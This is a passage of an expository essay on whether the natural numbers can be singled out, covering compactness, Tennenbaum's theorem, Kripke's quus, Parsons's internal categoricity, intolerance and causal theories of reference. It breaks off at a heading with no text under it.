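Härtig's quantifier, "there are equally many", is defined without using the notion of finiteness. If c is nonstandard, there are equally many numbers below c + 1 and below c, because we can pair c with 0, each standard number n with n + 1, and every other number with itself. The axiom that numbers are equal if they have equally many numbers below them then implies c + 1 = c, which contradicts Peano arithmetic. No formula of arithmetic defines this pairing, because the pairing treats standard and nonstandard numbers differently. If "equally many" required a definable pairing, the axiom would also be true in nonstandard models. Button and Walsh object that to understand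 the quantifier as intended, we seem to need a grasp of size in general, which includes the notions we wanted to secure.

Still, the weaker logics have an advantage over full second-order logic, because someone who finds "every set of real numbers" indefinite may have no doubts about "finitely many". With the quantifier "finitely many", a specification can require that the search for a contradiction halt at a step with only finitely many steps before it. This clause is false, as intended, if the search runs for ever.

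### The compactness limit

No choice of quantifier can exclude nonstandard numbers while preserving the compactness theorem. Suppose the theorem holds for a logic L that contains all first-order sentences with their usual meaning, and in which the truth of a sentence depends only on the symbols in it. Let T be any set of L-sentences that are true of the natural numbers.

The earlier argument for first-order arithmetic then applies to T. It adds a new name c for a number greater than every numeral. Giving c a meaning does not affect the sentences of T, so the natural numbers still make each finite part of the enlarged set true, and by compactness T has a nonstandard model. This argument works whichever quantifiers L contains, so no logic that excludes nonstandard numbers is compact.

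Some logics stronger than first-order logic still fail to make arithmetic categorical. With a quantifier for "uncountably many", we can state that there are not uncountably many numbers, which excludes the uncountable models. But compactness still holds in this logic for countable sets of sentences, which is enough for the argument above, so countable nonstandard models remain.

The loss of compactness also limits what a verifier can prove. In each of the five stronger logics, the axioms of arithmetic together with c > 0, c > S(0) and so on have no model. But no sound finite proof derives a contradiction from them, because it can use only finitely many of these sentences, and those do have a model. The omega-rule yields the contradiction, but from infinitely many premises.

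### Tennenbaum's theorem

In 1959 Stanley Tennenbaum announced that no countable nonstandard model of Peano arithmetic has computable addition or computable multiplication. This distinguishes the natural numbers from all other models of Peano arithmetic without any new quantifier.

We can label the elements of a countable model 0, 1, 2 and so on, in any order. The model's addition then becomes a function ⊕ from pairs of labels to labels. Addition in the model is computable if, for some labelling, a program can calculate ⊕. No labelling of a nonstandard model makes ⊕ computable, although Smith notes in *Tennenbaum's Theorem* (2014) that the order relation may be computable. A slightly simplified version of his proof has three steps.

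1. *Find two sets that no program can separate.* Number all the programs. Let A contain the numbers of those that output 0 when given their own number, and let B contain the numbers of those that output 1. Suppose that C contains all of A and nothing from B, and that program s decides membership in C by printing 1 for members and 0 for non-members. Now give s its own number. If it prints 1, then s is in C but also in B. If it prints 0, then s is in A but not in C. Both are impossible, so no program decides membership in C.

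2. *Encode such a set in one element of the model.* Peano arithmetic proves that for every m there is a number d with the following property: for each n < m, the nth prime divides d exactly if program n, given its own number, outputs 0 in fewer than m steps. (We get d by multiplying the appropriate primes.) This theorem is true in a nonstandard model, so we can choose a nonstandard m. Let C be the set of standard numbers n for which the nth prime divides d. If n is in A, the program outputs 0 after a standard number of steps, which is less than m, so n is in C. If n is in B, the program outputs 1, and Peano arithmetic proves that it doesn't also output 0, so n is not in C. By step 1, no program decides membership in C.

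3. *Recover the set by adding.* Suppose that a program could calculate ⊕. To find out whether n is in C, let p be the nth prime. Peano arithmetic proves that d divided by p has a quotient q and a remainder r smaller than p. The program can therefore search through the labels for a q such that p copies of q and r copies of 1 add up to d. The search always ends, and n is in C exactly when r is 0. The program would then decide membership in C, which contradicts step 2.

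A similar argument covers multiplication.

Smith also explains why an apparently simpler proof fails. No program can decide which programs halt, so we might try to encode the set of halting programs in d. But some programs that run forever "halt" in a nonstandard model at a nonstandard step, as the search for a contradiction does. The set that d encodes may therefore differ from the set of programs that really halt, and the unsolvability of the halting problem does not show that this set is undecidable. The sets A and B avoid this difficulty because nonstandard steps may add further programs to C, but never one from B.

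The theorem needs some induction, though not much. Kaye's *Tennenbaum's Theorem* notes that induction for formulas with bounded quantifiers is enough. But his *Diophantine problems* reports that Shepherdson found computable nonstandard models for a theory with induction only for quantifier-free formulas.

Whether a theory has a computable nonstandard model also depends on the choice of basic vocabulary. Fedor Pakhomov constructed a theory that has such a model and is equivalent to Peano arithmetic, in that each theory can define the other's symbols. Addition in this model is still not computable, but it is defined rather than basic. Lutz and Walsh (2023), in *A theory satisfying a strong version of Tennenbaum's theorem*, answer another of his questions with a consistent theory that has no computable model under any such change of vocabulary. Since Peano arithmetic does have a computable nonstandard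 model under Pakhomov's change, anyone who wants to use computability to exclude its nonstandard models needs a reason to require computable addition or multiplication in particular.

### Numbers as things we calculate with

Halbach and Horsten (2005) argue in *Computational Structuralism* that if we could not work out the sum of two objects even in principle, they would not be numbers. In 1965 Benacerraf had required the numbers to have the order type of the natural numbers and a computable ordering. Halbach and Horsten think the order-type requirement begs the question, so they drop it. They keep the computability requirement and extend it to addition and multiplication.

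Their proposal went through several versions, because textbooks define computability only for functions on natural numbers, and a model can contain anything. Labelling a model's elements with symbols and calculating with those would require knowing that every element has a symbol, which is as hard as knowing that every element has a standard numeral. In the final version, the intended models are themselves systems of notation, such as the Arabic or Roman numerals, with computable operations that satisfy the Peano axioms. By Tennenbaum's theorem, all these models are isomorphic.

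A notation can include several names for one number, such as 7 and 007. Godziszewski and Hamkins prove in *Computable Quotient Presentations of Models of Arithmetic and Set Theory* that the theorem still holds if a program can list the pairs of labels that stand for the same element. The proposal also relies on Church's thesis, the widely accepted claim that a program can compute whatever people can work out by following a step-by-step method.

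The requirement also excludes some isomorphic models. Horsten, in *Vom Zählen zu den Zahlen* ("From counting to the numbers", 2012), imagines an infinite collection of objects chosen arbitrarily from the universe. A star serves as zero, some mud as 1, and a shoe and a cat's hair as other numbers. The structure is isomorphic to the natural numbers, but nobody could calculate with these objects, because nothing about them indicates which comes next. No axioms in any of the logics considered so far could exclude this model.

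Øystein Linnebo asked Horsten why the ability to count isn't enough. Horsten answers that a child who can count as far as she likes may still be talking about a domain that contains further elements. The teacher can tell her that these are all the numbers there are, but she would need the concept of a finite number to understand this fully. Horsten thinks addition is different because the teacher presents the method as one for *any* two numbers, so mastering it means being able to add them all. This difference is doubtful because the method operates on numerals. If the domain contained an element without a numeral, the child could neither count up to it nor add it. The appeal to addition, like the appeal to counting, therefore works only if every number has a numeral.

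### Computing and describing computation

Button and Smith, in *The Philosophical Significance of Tennenbaum's Theorem*, consider a sceptic called Thoralf, who is willing to use model theory but doubts that we can single out the standard numbers. They compare Tennenbaum's theorem with an easier one, which says that a model of Peano arithmetic is standard if each of its elements has only finitely many predecessors. The easier theorem will not persuade Thoralf, because he wants to know how we understand "finitely many". Tennenbaum's theorem has the same problem because it appeals to computable functions, and a function is computable if a program can calculate each of its values in a finite number of steps. Anyone who uses Tennenbaum's theorem to explain our grasp of finite numbers therefore already relies on that grasp.

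Adding the sentence "addition is computable" to the axioms of Peano arithmetic has no effect, because Peano arithmetic already proves an encoded form of it, which says that the usual program for addition halts for every pair of numbers. The sentence is therefore true in every nonstandard model, where the program can add a nonstandard number c to itself and "halt" at a nonstandard step.

Walter Dean had tried to avoid this problem in 2002 by considering how fast a computation runs. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, for inputs of size n, it takes at most a·nᵏ steps, where a and k are fixed numbers. Dean observed that in a nonstandard model every computable set counts as decidable in polynomial time, which might suggest that "polynomial time" does not have its intended meaning there. Button and Smith reply that the definition has its intended meaning only if a, k and n are standard numbers.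 Dean later gave up this defence. His *Models and Computability* (2014) argues that the theorem supports the opposite conclusion, and that part of our vocabulary for computation is relative to a model.

Halbach and Horsten answer the charge of circularity by separating the ability to compute from the theory of computation. Observers who apply Tennenbaum's theorem to a person doing arithmetic need a concept of finiteness, but the person herself does not. The child in Horsten's example has to respond correctly when the teacher asks her to add 28 and 23, but she need not know that her method always works or even what a method is. Lewis's distinction between conforming to a constraint and stating it supports this reply. The fact that we compute sums is supposed to exclude the nonstandard models, and no one can reinterpret a fact as they could a sentence.

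Button and Smith respond that the fact covers too few cases, because people actually calculate only sums of manageable size. To cover all the numbers, we must speak of what people could do in principle, which means in any finite number of steps. We could defend the easier theorem in the same way, by defining the natural numbers as those that someone could write down as rows of strokes.

### Plus, quus and a physical adder

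Saul Kripke asked in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) whether anything about a person determines that she means addition by "plus". Suppose she has never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines a function called quus, which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are smaller than 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Her past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus. When she now answers 125 to "68 + 57?", a sceptic can ask why 5 would not have been the right answer, given how she used "plus" before. If she explains that she adds by counting two heaps together, the sceptic can find a similarly odd meaning for "count".

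Replacing her with a machine would not remove the problem. An adder that performed a billion sums per second for a hundred years would complete about 3 × 10¹⁸ of them. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ pairs of 64-bit numbers, so nearly all would remain untried. A function that differs from addition only on untried pairs would fit the adder's entire record. Real adders, like quus, depart from addition on some inputs. An eight-bit adder gives 44 for 200 + 100 because it drops the final carry. Engineers call this overflow and regard 300 as the right answer, but they know this from what the device is meant to do, not from its behaviour.

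Kripke's sceptic can reinterpret the algorithm for addition, even though it may give us more information than a record of its results. To add two numbers column by column, we need a table of only 200 cases, one for each pair of digits with or without a carry, and a machine can work through the whole table. The only other instruction is to do the same in the next column until no digits remain. The sceptic can take "the same" to mean "the same for the first forty columns, and after that write 5". This reading seems perverse, but the sums the machine has performed do not rule it out.

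Button and Smith point out that the nonstandard models raise a different problem from Kripke's. Quus violates the axioms of arithmetic. Since 56 quus 56 is 112, the axiom x + S(y) = S(x + y) requires 56 quus 57 to be 113, but 56 quus 57 is 5. The sentence "68 + 57 = 125" is true in every model of Peano arithmetic, standard or not. Someone who accepts the axioms therefore can't mean quus by "plus", as long as her other symbols keep their meanings.

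The nonstandard models agree with ordinary addition on every sum of standard numbers, and these are the only sums anyone performs. Suppose that a machine completed all infinitely many of them without error. This would settle whether it was computing plus or quus, but the machine would never have added anything to the nonstandard number c. Its record would fit a domain that contains c as well as one that doesn't. So answering Kripke's sceptic is not enough to exclude the nonstandard numbers. We must also assume that every number has a numeral. Halbach and Horsten build this into their account by taking the numbers to be numerals. But a numeral is a finite string of digits, and a nonstandard model of the theory of strings contains "numerals" with c digits.

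Horsten accepts that the universe presumably contains only finitely many written numerals. He also declines to argue with Kripke's sceptic. He assumes that we do single out the natural numbers and asks how we manage it. As an answer to this question, computing has a clear advantage over second-order logic, because people could calculate sums long before Dedekind formulated his axiom. Horsten adds that the world has to do its part by making the algorithm stop after finitely many steps. He relies on a similar physical assumption when he argues that nobody could count up to a nonstandard number if each count takes some minimum time and the moments of time are ordered like the real numbers. (Hartry Field also appeals to physical time.)

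Carrara, Plebani and Martino, in a chapter of Boccuni and Sereni's *Objectivity, Realism, and Proof* (2016), conclude that we should start with finiteness, which they regard as a primitive notion that no axioms fully capture. They think the ability to add cannot explain this notion, because we already have it by the time we can add. If practice does teach us what "finite" means, they say, counting is enough to teach it. They also point out that formulas are finite strings of symbols, so someone who doubts that "finite" has a definite meaning must also doubt that the axioms of Peano arithmetic belong to a definite formal language.

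## Uniqueness proved inside the language, and whether the doubt can be stated

Every proposal so far for singling out the natural numbers relied on a claim about models, and a sceptic could always ask how we understand the words in that claim, such as "all subsets", "finitely many" or "computable". In 1990 Charles Parsons instead expressed the uniqueness of the natural numbers as a sentence of second-order logic that can be proved with the ordinary rules of that logic. Logicians call this internal categoricity because the claim and its proof are both written in the language itself and mention neither models nor truth.

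### The axioms as a single formula

The second-order Peano axioms form a finite list, so we can join them into one formula. We replace the symbols for zero and successor with variables z and S. We also add a variable N for "is a natural number", since the domain may contain things that are not numbers. PA(N, z, S) then abbreviates the conjunction of five clauses:

1. N(z)
2. ∀x(N(x) → N(S(x)))
3. ∀x(N(x) → S(x) ≠ z)
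4. ∀x∀y[(N(x) ∧ N(y) ∧ S(x) = S(y)) → x = y]
5. ∀X[(X(z) ∧ ∀x((N(x) ∧ X(x)) → X(S(x)))) → ∀x(N(x) → X(x))]

A property N, an object z and a function S form a *number system* if they satisfy the formula PA(N, z, S). The natural numbers do, and so do the even numbers with "add two" as successor. As Button and Walsh emphasise, saying this differs from saying that a structure makes the Peano axioms true, because the latter is a claim about how sentences relate to objects, and PA(N, z, S) mentions no sentences.

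The claim that a relation R is an isomorphism between two number systems is also a formula. Iso(R) abbreviates the conjunction of these clauses, where "∃!" means "there is exactly one":

- ∀x∀y(R(x, y) → (N₁(x) ∧ N₂(y)))
- ∀x(N₁(x) → ∃!y R(x, y))
- ∀y(N₂(y) → ∃!x R(x, y))
- R(z₁, z₂)
- ∀x∀y(R(x, y) → R(S₁(x), S₂(y)))

The internal categoricity of arithmetic is the theorem

∀N₁∀z₁∀S₁∀N₂∀z₂∀S₂[(PA(N₁, z₁, S₁) ∧ PA(N₂, z₂, S₂)) → ∃R Iso(R)]

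It contains only variables and logical symbols, so there is no name or predicate left in it for Putnam to reinterpret.

### The proof

The proof needs only the ordinary rules of second-order logic and the comprehension axioms, which provide a set or relation for every formula. Suppose we have two number systems.

1. *Define R.* Call a relation Q closed if it relates z₁ to z₂ and if, whenever it relates a member x of N₁ to a member y of N₂, it also relates S₁(x) to S₂(y). Let R relate x to y exactly when every closed relation does. Comprehension yields R, and R is itself closed. The relation that holds between every member of N₁ and every member of N₂ is closed too, so R relates nothing outside the two systems.

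2. *R relates z₁ to z₂ alone.* Suppose R also related z₁ to some other object b. Take that one pair out of R. What remains is still closed, because z₁ is not a successor and so no rule about successors required the pair. But then there is a closed relation that does not relate z₁ to b, so R doesn't either.

3. *The property of having one partner passes to the successor.* Suppose R relates x to y and to nothing else. Since R is closed, it relates S₁(x) to S₂(y). If it also related S₁(x) to a different object b, we could take out that pair and again have a closed relation, because x is the only number whose successor is S₁(x), and y is its only partner. So S₁(x) has exactly one partner.

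4. *Apply induction twice.* Comprehension yields the set of all members of N₁ with exactly one partner. By the last two steps and induction in N₁, it contains the whole of N₁. The same argument with the systems exchanged, using induction in N₂, shows that every member of N₂ has exactly one partner in N₁.

Dedekind's proof also used induction in each system, but it relied on the full semantics to guarantee that the induction axioms covered the sets it needed. Here comprehension guarantees this, because both systems belong to one domain and the same variable X occurs in both induction axioms.

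*Tracing Internal Categoricity* (Väänänen 2020) shows that the second-order axioms for the real numbers are internally categorical too, because the classical proof of their categoricity uses only comprehension and the usual rules. This was not guaranteed, because no proof system proves every valid sentence of full second-order logic. The paper also notes that Adolf Lindenbaum and Alfred Tarski had already defined categoricity in 1936 as the provability of a similar sentence asserting categoricity in the theory of types.

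### Inside one Henkin model

Anything provable from comprehension is true in every Henkin model, including those with nonstandard numbers. So internal categoricity doesn't depend on whether X ranges over every subset of the domain. It also implies Dedekind's theorem, because full models are Henkin models.

The theorem applies to number systems that belong to the same Henkin model. If each system's set of numbers is in the model's collection of sets, then the model's collection of relations includes an isomorphism between the systems. As Väänänen explains, this is why logicians call the result internal. It doesn't apply to number systems in different Henkin models, which may have different structures.

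In the Henkin model described earlier, the search for a contradiction in the second-order axioms and comprehension "halts" at a nonstandard step. By internal categoricity, all the number systems in that model are isomorphic, so the search halts in every one of them. None of them consists of just the standard numbers, because such a system could not be isomorphic to one with nonstandard numbers. In a full model, the search halts in none of the number systems. The internal categoricity theorem is true in both models, so we can't use it to determine which of them we are talking about.

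### Two speakers and their numbers

Parsons applied the theorem to two speakers, Kurt and Michael. Each has his own words for "number", "zero" and "successor", and each accepts PA(N, z, S) for his own words. If they communicate well enough for each to add the other's vocabulary to his own language, both can prove the theorem and conclude that Kurt's numbers are isomorphic to Michael's.

If Kurt says that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, and Michael denies it, they can't both be right. The isomorphism matches Kurt's even numbers and primes with Michael's, so a counterexample in one system would correspond to a counterexample in the other. But the isomorphism doesn't settle whether Kurt's zero is the same object as Michael's. *Mathematical internal realism* (Button 2018) gives an example with two similar speakers, Solange and Tristan, in which Solange's zero might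 be Solange herself. She could then truthfully say that zero is hungry while Tristan truthfully denied it, but they wouldn't be disagreeing about arithmetic.

Button and Walsh separate two worries that Parsons has to answer. The first is whether Kurt's own words refer to anything definite. Parsons replies that we can only answer this kind of question by "acquiescence in our mother tongue", that is, by using our words to say what they refer to, as in "'27' refers to 27". Van Fraassen said much the same about "cat". The second worry, which Button and Walsh call mathematical solipsism, is that each person might have private numbers, and Parsons's reply does not rule this out. The theorem addresses this worry by providing intersubjectivity, in that Kurt and Michael share a practice, but it does not show that they are talking about the same objects.

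### Open-ended induction

Parsons, along with Vann McGee and Shaughan Lavine, used an induction schema for this instead of second-order quantifiers. The schema is like that of first-order Peano arithmetic, but they understood it as open-ended. The ordinary schema has one axiom for each formula in the language of arithmetic. The open-ended one also covers formulas in any vocabulary that people may add later. Kurt's induction therefore applies to predicates built from Michael's words as soon as Kurt learns them.

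Ludușan sets out the case for reading induction as an open-ended schema. McGee thinks that learning to use such a schema is a fundamental step in learning arithmetic. Lavine points out that mathematicians have never hesitated to use induction for predicates from outside arithmetic. One of his examples is the power xⁿ of a group element x, defined by taking x⁰ to be the identity and multiplying by x at each further step. Proving that xⁿ has exactly one value for every n requires induction for a formula that contains the group's multiplication sign. If induction covered only the language of arithmetic, this everyday proof would be illegitimate.

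Lavine also argued that the open-ended schema excludes nonstandard models. Given such a model, we add a predicate for its standard numbers, and induction fails for that predicate. Ludușan objects that this argument begs the question, following a criticism Field made in a similar context. Someone who already has a predicate that refers to exactly the standard numbers does not need the schema, because they could add the axiom that every number satisfies the predicate.

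### The first-order version

Väänänen proves a version of internal categoricity without second-order quantifiers. He takes one domain with two pairs of operations, (+, ×) and (+′, ×′). Each pair satisfies the Peano axioms, and each induction schema covers all formulas that contain any of the four symbols. It then follows in first-order logic that the two systems are isomorphic, and a formula in the four symbols defines the isomorphism.

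In Peano arithmetic a single number can encode a finite list, so the formula φ(a, b) can express that some number encodes a list matching the numbers of the first system up to a, in order, with those of the second system up to b. Induction in the first system shows that every a has a partner b, and induction in the second shows that every b has a partner a. Further inductions show that no number has two partners and that the matching preserves addition and multiplication. All these inductions are for formulas with mixed vocabulary, so the ordinary schema would not permit them.

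This is compatible with Peano arithmetic having many countable models with different structures. Suppose the domain is the natural numbers, + and × are ordinary addition and multiplication, and +′ and ×′ are chosen so that the same objects form a nonstandard model. Both systems satisfy the ordinary Peano axioms. Using + and ×, we can express in a formula that some finite list starts with the second system's zero, continues by adding its 1 at each step, and ends with x. This formula is true of exactly the standard elements of the second system, so induction fails for it there, even though the second system satisfies induction for every formula in its own vocabulary.

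Väänänen describes first-order arithmetic as categorical "in [its] own vicinity", meaning among the alternatives that the language can express. But the domain may be nonstandard, and then both systems being compared contain nonstandard elements, and the isomorphism maps those in one to those in the other.

### Which extensions count?

For Kurt and Michael to prove that their numbers match, each must apply induction to predicates that use the other's words. In 2001, Hartry Field questioned whether they are entitled to do this. According to Kearney's *Mathematical Determinacy and Internal Categoricity* (2020), Field denies that we can assume Kurt's predicates refer to Michael's numbers at all, and so denies that the induction proves anything about those numbers.

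Suppose Kurt has only the standard numbers but Michael's include a nonstandard number c. Kurt defines a predicate for those of Michael's numbers that he can match with his own. The predicate is true of Michael's zero and of the successor of everything it is true of, but not of c. If Michael accepts induction for this predicate with Kurt's meaning, it follows that the predicate is true of c, which is a contradiction. He could reject that instance of induction, which would show that his schema was never fully open-ended. Or he could accept the axiom's wording but interpret Kurt's predicate as true of c as well. They would then show no disagreement in conversation, and both would recite the uniqueness theorem.

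The argument therefore depends on what "any vocabulary that people may add" covers. If it covers a predicate for every subset of the numbers, the schema is equivalent to the second-order induction axiom under the full semantics. Button and Walsh make this point about a logic with free set variables but no set quantifiers, in which arithmetic is categorical only because a free variable is read as if an unwritten "for all X" preceded it. If the schema covers only the predicates that people introduce, it excludes c only if one of those predicates separates the standard numbers from the rest, and the sceptic doubts that any of them does. Kearney reports that Jared Warren and Daniel Waxman see little hope that the schema could secure more than full second-order logic, since it amounts to a fragment of that logic.

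The schema does have the advantage that people can commit to it without first understanding "all subsets", much as they can promise to obey future laws without knowing what these will be. But this commitment doesn't determine which predicates will later be added to the language.

### Intolerance

Button and Walsh derive a stronger-sounding result, which they call intolerance, from internal categoricity. Let φ be any formula about a number system whose quantifiers are restricted to that system's numbers. Then second-order logic proves

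∀N∀z∀S(PA(N, z, S) → φ) ∨ ∀N∀z∀S(PA(N, z, S) → ¬φ)

Either φ holds in every number system or ¬φ holds in every number system. To prove this, suppose both fail. Then φ is false in one number system and true in another. This is impossible, because the two systems are isomorphic and an isomorphism preserves the truth value of every such formula.

Unlike the claim about numbers, the corresponding claim about groups is false. Each group either is or isn't commutative, but multiplication is commutative in some groups and not in others, so "all groups are commutative or no groups are" is false.

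Intolerance is compatible with incompleteness, because we can prove that one of two alternatives holds without being able to prove either. If φ states that the search for a contradiction halts, the axioms prove neither φ nor ¬φ, assuming they are consistent. In each Henkin model, φ has the same truth value in all the number systems, but that value differs between models.

Button nevertheless uses intolerance to argue that arithmetic is perfectly precise. He proposes that a claim is indeterminate if we could make it right or wrong by sharpening our concepts in different ways. For example, "this man is bald" may be indeterminate because we could draw the line between bald and not bald in different places. Sharpening the concept of number in different ways can't change whether an arithmetical claim is right, since by intolerance all number systems agree. He therefore interprets the theorem to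 mean, for each φ, that it is determinate whether φ. He calls the resulting position internalism. An internalist accepts the axioms without reservation, reasons from them, and doesn't explain their meaning by choosing a model.

The same reasoning applies to set theory, where it is more controversial. McGee proved a version of internal categoricity for pure sets, which are sets built up only from sets. His theorem requires the first-order quantifiers to range over everything without restriction, and it adds an axiom to second-order set theory saying that all the non-sets form a set. Button obtains a similar theorem from four axioms, one of which states that there are exactly as many pure sets as there are objects. The corresponding intolerance theorem implies that it is determinate whether the continuum hypothesis is true. Button admits that many people will think this can't be so easy. He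 replies that the hypothesis may be determinate even if nobody can ever know its truth value, and that someone who rejects the conclusion could reject the form of comprehension the proof depends on, which defines a set by quantifying over all sets, including the one being defined.

Väänänen proves that two membership relations on the same domain are isomorphic if each satisfies the axioms of first-order set theory, including the instances that mention the other relation. He explains that Cohen's countable models, which disagree on the continuum hypothesis, are not a counterexample, because when we construct them we check the axioms only for formulas that don't mention the other model. So they don't meet the theorem's condition, just as the nonstandard model of arithmetic didn't.

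### Do the speakers share a logic?

In *Structure and Categoricity*, Button and Walsh say that internal categoricity can't help explain how the meaning of mathematical language gets fixed, or defeat a sceptic who uses model theory. The theorem mentions no sentences and no relation between sentences and objects. If we add a semantics and ask what the theorem's quantifiers range over, we again have to choose between full and Henkin models. In their 2018 book *Philosophy and Model Theory*, they accept that Kurt and Michael might produce the same proof line by line and still mean different things by it.

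Kearney thinks the difficulty goes deeper and affects even an internalist who never mentions models. What Kurt and Michael do in public, he argues, is follow the same rules of proof. To get a contradiction from their disagreement, we have to put both sets of axioms into a single deductive system with shared set variables. He calls this the Common System Assumption. For the sentence "the search halts", the difference looks like this, provided that the second-order axioms are consistent:

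| Axioms | Consistent? |
|---|---|
| Kurt's axioms, with "the search halts" | yes |
| Michael's axioms, with "the search never halts" | yes |
| both, each with induction for its own vocabulary only | yes |
| both, with set variables in common | no |

The third row is consistent because a model for Kurt and a separate model for Michael can exist together. Following the rules of proof therefore doesn't rule out a disagreement in which neither speaker is wrong. Button concedes that he can't guarantee that two speakers share a logical language, and that if they don't, both might be right. He finds it hard to see how they could fail to share one, since an internalist understands a logical language through its rules of proof and the speakers accept the same rules. Kearney answers that "sharing a logical language" can't just mean accepting the same rules, because the first three rows meet that condition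 too.

Kearney is right about what follows from the rules alone, but his argument matters less for people who talk to each other, because they share a language. He agrees that it is reasonable to assume that two speakers mean the same thing until something indicates otherwise. If Kurt and Michael discover that they disagree about the search, they must conclude that either one of them is wrong or they have not been speaking the same language. Internal categoricity rules out the more comfortable conclusion that they mean the same thing but each is right about his own numbers.

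Button and Walsh compare any remaining doubt to the worry that Kurt, who has always used "green" as Michael does, might one day apply it to red things. They say no theorem can exclude this. Kearney rejects the comparison because his argument assumes that both speakers will always follow the rules and that those rules have definite requirements.

Maddy and Väänänen judge categoricity theorems by what their users wanted from them. Dedekind wanted to characterise the numbers without relying on intuitions of space or time, and they think he succeeded. They regard his theorem as already "weakly internal", because it states directly what a simply infinite system must be like, without mentioning sentences that are true in it. Its proof still takes place in a background theory of sets, but Stephen Simpson and Keita Yokoyama showed that a system weaker than Peano arithmetic is enough. Maddy and Väänänen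 conclude that the theorems worked better in historical cases like this one, where the question came from within mathematics, than in the recent work of Parsons and of Button and Walsh, which uses them for metaphysical questions that arise before any theory. This fits the results above, since internal categoricity answers the mathematical question of whether the axioms leave room for two different number systems side by side, but not Putnam's question about reference.

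### Formulas are finite strings

Some philosophers think the sceptic's question is defective. The sceptic uses model theory to argue that "natural number" does not pick out a definite structure. But model theory is about formulas, which are finite strings of symbols. Timothy Bays and Hartry Field have both pointed out that the sceptic's tools therefore require the notion of finiteness. The step-by-step definition of truth in a model requires it too.

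The sceptic uses the compactness theorem, which is about finite sets of sentences, to obtain the nonstandard number c. If "finite" had no definite meaning, neither would the theorem. There would also be no definite answer to which strings are axioms of Peano arithmetic, as Carrara, Plebani and Martino noted. For example, a nonstandard model can contain a nonstandard number that encodes an "induction axiom" with infinitely many symbols.

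This argument shows that nobody can consistently rely on the compactness theorem in its ordinary sense and deny that "finite" has a definite meaning. It doesn't explain how the word came to have that meaning. It also doesn't show that "all subsets of an infinite domain" has a definite meaning, because we can describe formulas and proofs without that notion. So a sceptic about the continuum hypothesis can accept everything Bays and Field say about finiteness.

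### Describing our own model as deviant

A second argument, which Button and Walsh find in the work of Thomas Tymoczko, A. W. Moore and Button, concerns the sceptic's description of the deviant model. The sceptic presents a countable model of set theory and asks how we know that our own talk of sets isn't about this model. If it is, our word "countable" applies only to sets for which the model contains a pairing with the natural numbers, and the model's whole domain is not one of these. So in our language, "that model is countable" would be false. But we understood the sceptic's description, and it was true, so our language is not about that model.

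All three philosophers took the idea from Putnam's argument about brains in vats. If a brain had always been in a vat, its word "vat" would not refer to real vats, so it could not truly say "I am a brain in a vat".

Button gives a version that works for any model M and doesn't depend on the word "countable". He uses the theorem that the domain of every model leaves something out. If D is the domain of M, then by the reasoning of Russell's paradox, the set of all sets in D that are not members of themselves can't be in D. Suppose someone worries that our quantifiers range only over D. To state the worry we have to speak of M, and we can then prove that there is something outside D. Our quantifiers range over that thing too, so they are not confined to D.

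Button concludes that no model is the intended interpretation of our set theory as a whole, because the same proof applies to every model, including the standard one. For arithmetic, he can prove within set theory that all the number systems yield isomorphic models, and he is happy to call these the intended ones. He therefore treats Putnam's remark that either use fixes the interpretation or nothing can as a real choice. He holds that use fixes the interpretation of arithmetic, but that nothing can fix the interpretation of the theory in which we talk about models.

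The same reasoning applies to numbers. Suppose our word "number" covers a nonstandard number c. Our word "finite" must then be deviant in the same way, since we call a set finite if it has as many members as there are numbers below some number. c therefore has only "finitely many" predecessors in our sense of the word. The sceptic's description of c as a number with infinitely many predecessors would be false in our language, so we could never truly say that our numbers include such a number.

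### The doubt as a reductio

These arguments work against a sceptic who asserts that our numbers are nonstandard or that our sets are those of some countable model. But a sceptic need not assert either claim. The sceptical argument can be a reductio, which refutes a view by drawing an absurd conclusion from it, and Putnam intended his as one.

Understood as a reductio, the argument begins with what the opponent accepts:

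1. "Finite" and "natural number" have a definite meaning, and model theory is in good order.
2. We understand mathematical words by learning and using theories, without a special faculty for perceiving numbers.
3. For a theory to have a definite meaning, something about its use must single out one structure from among its models.

The sceptic uses the model theory that the first premise allows to show that no formal theory, with only its rules of proof, singles out a structure for the numbers. The three premises therefore conflict. The sceptic's reliance on "finite" is no objection to this argument, because the sceptic takes the notion from the opponent and need not keep it at the end.

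However, the reductio doesn't show which premise to give up. The self-undermining arguments give some reason to keep the first, because someone who rejects it can no longer say what a formula is, and so can't say what a formal theory is or what was wrong with using one. Platonists reject the second premise. Button rejects the third, and so does Putnam, at least if "singling out" means choosing from models that we imagine as existing independently of any description. Rejecting the third premise seems the most reasonable response for someone who has no doubts about arithmetic but doesn't believe in a special mental faculty. But it means giving up the hope that model theory could explain how our words came to have their meaning.

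The sceptic can still suggest that our words fall short in a way we can't express. Button replies that if we don't understand the worry, we are entitled to set it aside. This is a fair reply to a sceptic who wants to persuade us, but our failure to understand a possibility doesn't rule it out.

Neither argument removes the deviant models of a formal specification. When engineers describe a model in which a program halts at a nonstandard step, or in which "Person" applies to crates, they use English and don't need the specification's symbols, so the description doesn't undermine itself. Only someone whose own word "person" already stood for crates would be unable to describe the swapped reading.

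## Causation, physical time and natural properties as constraints on reference

English speakers can reject the swapped reading because their word "person" already refers to people. On Lewis's view, it refers to them because of a constraint that holds whether or not anybody states it. Philosophers have looked for such a constraint in the causes of our words, the structure of physical time and the natural similarities among things.

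### Causal theories and causal descriptivism

According to a causal theory, a word refers to whatever stands in the right causal relation to its use. Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, finds this strategy in work by Jerry Fodor and Hartry Field. They hope to describe a causal relation between words and objects without using terms such as "refers" or "means", and to show that this relation is reference. A sentence's truth conditions then follow from what its words refer to. Michael Devitt defended a causal constraint on reference against Putnam in 1983.

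On a causal theory, "person" refers to the things whose presence led people to adopt the word and still prompts them to use it. Crates do neither, so the swapped reading fails. A reading on which "cat" refers to dogs fails for the same reason. Both fail even if they make all our sentences true, because that is not what determines reference on this theory.

Causal descriptivism, which looks very similar, says that a word refers to whatever fits a description that speakers associate with it, and that the description mentions causes. Lewis gives the example of a speaker for whom beech trees are whatever causes her uses of "beech tree" in a certain way. This works well for one new word at a time, when "causes" already has a meaning. If we apply it to the whole vocabulary at once, the causal description is just more theory.

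Lewis nevertheless prefers causal descriptivism. He thinks causal theories fail in some cases where ordinary descriptions succeed. For example, we can introduce a name for the first child born in the next century, although that child has not yet caused anything. Causal descriptions also combine easily with other kinds of description. But this preference means he needs a different constraint to answer Putnam.

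### Which cause is the referent?

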